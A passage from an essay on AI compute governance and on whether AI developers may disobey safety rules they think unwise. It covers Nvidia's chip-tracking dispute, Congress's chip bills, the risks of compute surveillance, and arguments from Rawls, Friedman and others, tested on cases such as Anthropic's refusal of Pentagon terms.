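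The industry also questioned whether location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. If Foster is right, Nvidia let its trade association make a technical objection that its representatives didn't share, although a feasible feature can still create security risks.

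By the end of November Nvidia had changed course. It announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can help locate chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the company also promised to apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to AI servers worldwide. The software fits Nvidia's long-standing preference for code over hardware, but it is no longer optional for those customers. Nvidia may have hoped to prevent a stricter law, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to appear before Congress.

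Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but said the company had complied with export controls (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether the country could trust such companies with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

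The same day, Scott agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and address Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, but Congress had not passed the defence bill by early December.

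Nvidia had won a similar fight in 2025, when it lobbied with White House support to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's defence bill. Senator Jim Banks said at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing his bill and was now claiming to support it. Throughout the dispute the company opposed only proposed rules, so it wasn't defying the law.

The Chip Security Act would give the US government little new power over a frontier developer at home, because it covers exported chips. A device that could limit training inside the United States is much further from being ready. Ansari describes one design that would put 10,000 tiny security circuits on each chip, using less than 1% of its transistors. The circuits would count down an allowance of computation, and the chip would need a new licence when the allowance ran out. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop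 such controls and another four years to install them widely enough to matter. Until then, officials will have to work through the companies that run the data centres.

### Surveillance and concentrated control

Monitoring compute means monitoring the people who use it. If cloud companies had to identify every large customer and ask what the computing was for, officials could learn about a newspaper's investigation or a rival party's campaign software as well as a dangerous training run. The risk to privacy depends heavily on how much information is collected. Ansari describes a proposal in which a provider would count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning near a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Checking what a model is learning would require much deeper access and could expose trade secrets and private conversations.

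The power to switch off compute is also open to abuse. Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. The government used contracts and designations, which left the company's data centres running. An administration that could stop a developer's chips directly could do far more damage before a judge heard the case. Foreign governments have a similar worry about chips that Washington can track or disable, because people abroad who rely on them, such as staff at a hospital in Malaysia, can't vote in American elections.

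Some of the proposals would also give more power to the largest technology companies. Barnett suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent through the cloud, because inspectors can monitor a few large data centres more easily than thousands of small ones. That would make universities and start-ups more dependent on the five companies that own 71% of the world's AI compute, several of which compete with their own cloud customers.

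Sastry and colleagues support using compute to regulate AI, but they take these dangers seriously. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, protecting privacy and reviewing the controls regularly. They also discuss requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run begins. The same idea could apply to stopping one. If a shutdown needed both a judge's order and the cooperation of the company running the data centre, the government would respond more slowly to a real emergency, but a president could not use the power alone against a developer that had criticised him.

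## Can a company be right to disobey a rule it thinks unwise?

A developer might benefit from breaking a rule, but that doesn't settle whether it should. Many people think a person is sometimes right to break an unjust law. The question is harder when a company breaks the law, or when the law is merely foolish.

### The penalty as a price

Easterbrook and Fischel (1982), in *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers*, argued that managers should break some regulations when doing so is profitable. Their article was about takeovers, which the target company's managers sometimes sue to stop, claiming that the deal would break antitrust law. Easterbrook and Fischel argued that these managers were defending their own positions, and that they were not free to pursue their own ideas of the public interest at investors' expense. On lawbreaking, they reasoned that the penalties Congress sets show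 how much it wants companies to sacrifice to comply. They excluded laws against violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves.

Suppose breaking a rule would do $500 million of harm to other people, and a company that breaks it expects to pay exactly $500 million. If obeying costs $200 million, the company obeys. If obeying costs $800 million, the company breaks the rule and pays. On these assumptions, society is then $300 million better off than if the company had obeyed out of respect for the law.

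The assumptions rarely hold. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies are detected. At that rate, a $500 million fine amounts to an expected penalty of about $167 million. A company that could have obeyed for $200 million would break the rule to save an expected $33 million, and other people would suffer $500 million of harm. The fine would have to be $1.5 billion for the expected penalty to equal the harm. California's $1 million maximum under SB 53 is an even worse measure of harm, since a biological attack would do far more damage than that.

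Williams (1998), in *Corporate Compliance with the Law in the Era of Efficiency*, objected to treating the penalty for breaking a law as a price. Contract law often lets people break a promise if they pay damages, and Easterbrook and Fischel in effect applied the same idea to public law. But a regulation, unlike a private bargain, is a community's decision about how its members must behave. On Williams's view, paying the fine doesn't satisfy the duty to obey, so her objection would stand even if every fine matched the harm.

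A penalty can also be low for reasons unrelated to how much legislators care. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, argues that people can have a moral duty to obey laws that officials barely enforce, because the officials may lack resources or want to protect privacy. A government might inspect AI companies lightly to avoid reading their users' conversations. A developer that took this as permission to break the rules would be exploiting the government's restraint.

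The manager in this argument is Kagan and Scholz's amoral calculator, who gives no special weight to whether a rule is unwise. Easterbrook and Fischel would also have little sympathy for a manager who gave up profits on grounds of conscience, as Anthropic appeared to do when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

### Friedman's condition

The economist Milton Friedman famously argued in 1970 that managers should make as much money as possible, but only while "conforming to the basic rules of the society", in both law and ethical custom (quoted in Admati and colleagues). Ostas (2004), in *Cooperate, Comply, or Evade?*, notes that Friedman assumed a duty to obey the law without explaining it.

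Friedman also complained that executives who spend company money on social causes are in effect taxing shareholders without being elected to do so. This objection counts against a developer that pays fines to resist a bad law. Friedman asked managers to respect both law and ethical custom but didn't say what to do when the two conflict.

*Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (Elhauge 2005) gives managers more freedom to act on their values, but only within the law. A timber company may decline to clear-cut a forest even if doing so would be legal and profitable. Legislators can't write a law that catches all harmful conduct without also forbidding some good conduct, so society relies on conscience and public disapproval to discourage the harm that the law misses. By the same reasoning, a developer may withhold a dangerous model even when no law requires it to. Elhauge thinks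 managers have a duty to obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, and Delaware's courts hold the same view.

Ostas goes further, arguing that businesspeople should evade immoral laws, comply with morally neutral ones and cooperate with the purpose of just ones. An unwise rule is usually morally neutral. If a regulator orders a developer to run a useless test, the developer wastes some money but wrongs nobody by running it. Ostas would let the company follow the letter of such a rule without supporting its aims.

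### Can a company commit civil disobedience?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually aimed at changing the law or government policy. Those who commit it accept the legal consequences, which shows their respect for the legal system as a whole. Rawls thought it justified mainly against clear and serious injustice, such as denying some citizens the vote, and normally only after legal appeals to the majority had failed. Simmons explains in *Disobedience and Its Objects* (2010) that Rawls was writing about nearly just societies, meaning constitutional democracies that contain some serious injustices.

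A developer can easily meet some of these conditions by announcing its refusal, explaining its reasons and asking for a change in the law. It won't usually need violence, though a company running a dangerous model could hurt people unintentionally.

Conscience is harder to attribute to a company, which has none of its own and whose directors may disagree about why they are refusing. Ripken (2024), in *Corporate Civil Disobedience*, thinks that companies can still achieve the aims of civil disobedience, which are to expose injustice, start a public argument and bring about reform. A company's protest may well have those effects. But people trusted the civil rights marchers partly because the marchers had so little to gain financially, whereas a developer that refuses a costly rule saves money immediately.

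A company also can't go to jail. If a court fines it, the shareholders bear the loss, including those who opposed the breach. A chief executive who owns 2% of the shares loses $2 for every $100 of the fine. Admati and colleagues point out that companies can also insure managers against personal penalties or pay them more to make up for the risk. A manager who wanted to accept punishment in Rawls's sense would have to refuse both the insurance and the extra pay.

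Corporate disobedience also raises a question of political equality. Companies can't vote, but large developers are not shut out of politics in the way that some people are by law, because they can hire lobbyists, meet ministers and fund election campaigns. A philosophy article with almost the same title as Ripken's, *Corporate civil disobedience* (2025), argues that large companies are run from the top, rather like authoritarian governments, and are unlikely to meet the usual conditions. It makes more allowance for small businesses, and for corporate resistance when democracy itself is under attack.

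Rawls's standard for justified disobedience may be too strict. *Disaggregating Political Authority* reports that many theorists think he gave too much weight to obeying the law. A looser standard would make it easier for a company to justify resisting an unjust law, but the law would still have to be unjust. A badly chosen compute threshold is a mistake rather than an injustice, and citizens of any democracy have to put up with many mistakes.

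### The developer's argument

A developer that wants to refuse a safety rule is more likely to appeal to its expertise than to Rawls. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer understands its technology better than the government does.
2. Obeying the rule would cause serious harm.
3. Lawful objection would take too long to prevent that harm.
4. Therefore, the developer may refuse to obey.

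AI developers often know more about their own models than regulators do. Anthropic's engineers, for example, know more about how Claude behaves than anyone at the Commerce Department does. But whether a rule is wise also depends on things outside the laboratory, such as what foreign spies are trying to steal and how hospitals would cope if a model failed. Officials may know more about these. Outside testers also sometimes find weaknesses in a model that the company's engineers missed.

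Others also find it hard to use the developer's knowledge, because the developer is judging its own product. Suppose three in ten proposed safety rules would do more harm than good. An independent expert objects to 95% of the harmful rules and 10% of the good ones. When the expert objects to a rule, the chance that it is harmful rises from 30% to 80%. A developer also objects to 95% of the harmful rules, but because rules cost it money, it objects to 80% of the good ones too. When the developer objects to a rule, the chance that it is harmful rises to only 34%.

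The developer may be sincere in all of these cases, because people who have spent years and billions of dollars on a product find reasons to think it safe. A developer can reduce this bias by giving its evidence to people who have no stake in the outcome, but then the case for refusing rests more on their judgment than on the developer's.

Another difficulty arises when several developers judge a rule separately, a problem Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose five developers are subject to a good rule that works only if all of them obey it. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the rule is harmful, and their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will refuse to comply and the rule will fail for everyone.

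The second premise is strongest when an order requires a developer to do something harmful. For example, a government might forbid a company to repair a flaw that criminals are already exploiting. But most safety rules require a developer to wait, test or disclose. Obeying these can still do harm, since a delayed medical model might have saved lives. The developer has to compare that harm with what could happen if it disobeys and is wrong. It also usually has other options, such as withdrawing the product.

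A developer may also argue that its rivals are ignoring the rule. *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* accepts that compliance can be unfair to a law-abiding business when it is expensive and competitors break the law with impunity, but treats what follows from this as a difficult question. The unfairness gives the developer a good complaint against the regulator, but it is a weaker excuse to the people the rule protects, because another company ignoring the rule adds to their danger.

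Whether lawful objection takes too long depends on the rule. The EU adopted the AI Act two years before the Commission could enforce its duties for general-purpose models, so developers had plenty of time to object. Emergency orders leave less time, but judges can act quickly. Judge Lin suspended most of the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. That would be too slow if someone were going to die the next day, but a 17-day wait doesn't justify refusing an order that only delays a product launch.

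In the United States, a company can often break a statute and argue in its defence that the statute is invalid, but it generally can't do this with a court injunction. In 1963 Martin Luther King and other civil rights leaders defied an Alabama court's order not to march in Birmingham without a permit. The Supreme Court upheld their punishment in 1967 because they had not first asked a court to lift the order. It did not decide whether the order was constitutional. Two years later it overturned a conviction for breaking the permit law itself.

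Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not yet follow, because knowing better than the government does not by itself give someone the authority to overrule it. Laws settle disagreements among people who each believe they are right, and a law that bound only those who agreed with it could not do that. The developer would need to show that the harm is grave enough to outweigh this reason to obey, and showing that a rule is unwise is seldom enough to establish that.

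### The democratic objection and the reply

If a developer can choose which laws to obey, people who never elected it have to live with its choices. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one person dominates another when they can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. This is true even if the powerful person is kind and never interferes. Hamilton thinks technology companies already have this power, partly because they change their products faster than governments can regulate them. On this view, a developer that ignored a safety rule for good reasons would still dominate the public, since nothing would stop it from ignoring rules for bad reasons.

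Pollman finds a principle in corporate law that companies should seek legal change through lawful, democratic processes. A developer can testify, lobby, publish its evidence and sue. If it still loses, it has the same obligation to comply as a citizen who fails to change a law.

But governments can also dominate people, and companies sometimes check that power by refusing to cooperate. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that the telephone company Qwest had refused to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records because the agency had no court order. If every company hands over whatever officials ask for, officials may never have to justify their requests to a judge.

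Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and McSherry argued in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (2026) that the Pentagon had acted unconstitutionally in Anthropic's case. Judge Lin agreed, though the D.C. Circuit upheld one designation. Whichever court was right, Anthropic's refusal was useful because it led the courts to review the government's conduct.

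A rule isn't legitimate just because companies obey it. Mei and Broyde (2025) point out in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that Meta and Google changed their products to suit European law because disobedience would have been expensive. They defend a right of lawful resistance, but they give it to individuals and communities facing AI systems that perform public functions. If a developer used this argument to justify disobeying a rule, people might use it to refuse the developer's own products.

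This reply to the democratic objection supports refusing unlawful demands. It gives little support to a developer who disobeys a rule that a legislature properly passed and that courts are willing to review, because the government is then already subject to the checks the reply requires. Officials who bypass those checks have a weaker claim to obedience.

When officials demand user data, the checks on each request matter more than a general policy of refusing or obeying. The US request to identify a ChatGPT user from their prompts concerned child safety. Abdalla calls it appropriately scoped and says it helped to solve a disturbing case, but also that officials could misuse the same technique without proper safeguards. Refusing all such requests would have obstructed that investigation, but granting them all might help officials find a journalist's source. Asking a judge to examine each request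 protects legitimate investigations as well as journalists.

### Surveillance and safety rules

Many people who admired Anthropic for refusing to allow mass surveillance would condemn a developer that refused to follow a safety rule. Both judgments may reflect only a preference for privacy and safety. To show otherwise, these people need a principle that sometimes goes against their preferences.

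Declining a contract term, as Anthropic did, is legally different from disobeying a rule, because nobody has to accept a customer's terms. Suppose a government wanted a model for a vaccination campaign, and the supplier refused because its owners disliked vaccines. Anyone who says Anthropic was entitled to refuse must say the same of this supplier. They can still criticise the supplier's reasons, because a company can be entitled to refuse and still be wrong to do so. They must also accept that Meta was entitled not to sign the EU's voluntary code.

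The legal difference would disappear if Congress made the surveillance compulsory. Anthropic's defenders would then have to argue that the law was gravely unjust, and their opponents could reply that the surveillance might prevent terrorist attacks.

A second principle is that refusing to do something is easier to justify than insisting on doing it. A developer that won't help with surveillance leaves the government free to find someone else, while one that releases a forbidden model exposes people to it whether they like it or not. This principle favours Anthropic's refusal whether or not its view of surveillance was correct, and it would equally protect a company that declined to build a safety tool. It is less convincing when the developer is the only possible supplier, because its refusal then blocks the government's policy.

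### Four tests for a refusal

People who disagree about a rule can still ask who would bear the risk if the developer were wrong, whether it disobeyed openly, whether anyone could undo the effects, and whether a court could review the dispute.

| Case | Who bore the risk? | Was it open? | Could anyone undo it? | Could courts review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon's clause | Mainly Anthropic, but also soldiers if the replacement was worse | Yes | Yes, by signing later or changing supplier | Yes, they reviewed the government's response |
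| X in Brazil | Brazilian users and institutions | Yes | Partly, since many people had already seen the posts | Yes, but X defied the court itself |
| Clearview's unpaid fines | People in its photographs | Yes | Partly, by deleting the photographs | Yes, though it let the Dutch deadline for objections pass |
| xAI's turbines in Southaven | People living nearby | Partly | No, since they had already breathed the exhaust | Yes, after the NAACP sued |
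| Cruise's accident report | Other road users | No | Partly, by correcting the report | Not while the facts stayed hidden |

Refusing to publish a summary of training data does fairly well on these tests. If a court rules against the developer, it can publish the summary the next day, though authors may have lost time to defend their rights. Secretly training a forbidden model does badly on all four. Outsiders bear much of the risk, no judge knows there is anything to review, and nobody can be sure of deleting every copy of the weights afterwards.

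Openness is necessary to justify disobedience, but it counts for little on its own. Clearview was open about rejecting European law, and that didn't help the people in its photographs. Access to the courts matters more, because a developer that can get a quick hearing has little reason to decide the dispute itself. Such a developer should usually obey the rule while it sues, as long as obeying does no lasting harm.

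The tests can still conflict. Suppose the president ordered a developer to put its model in an autonomous weapon within 24 hours, and its engineers expected the weapon to kill civilians by mistake. The developer could refuse openly, ask a judge for an emergency hearing and deliver the model later if it lost. Those facts favour refusal, as does the irreversible harm obedience might do. But if the engineers were wrong, soldiers who had no say in the company's decision might die waiting for the weapon.
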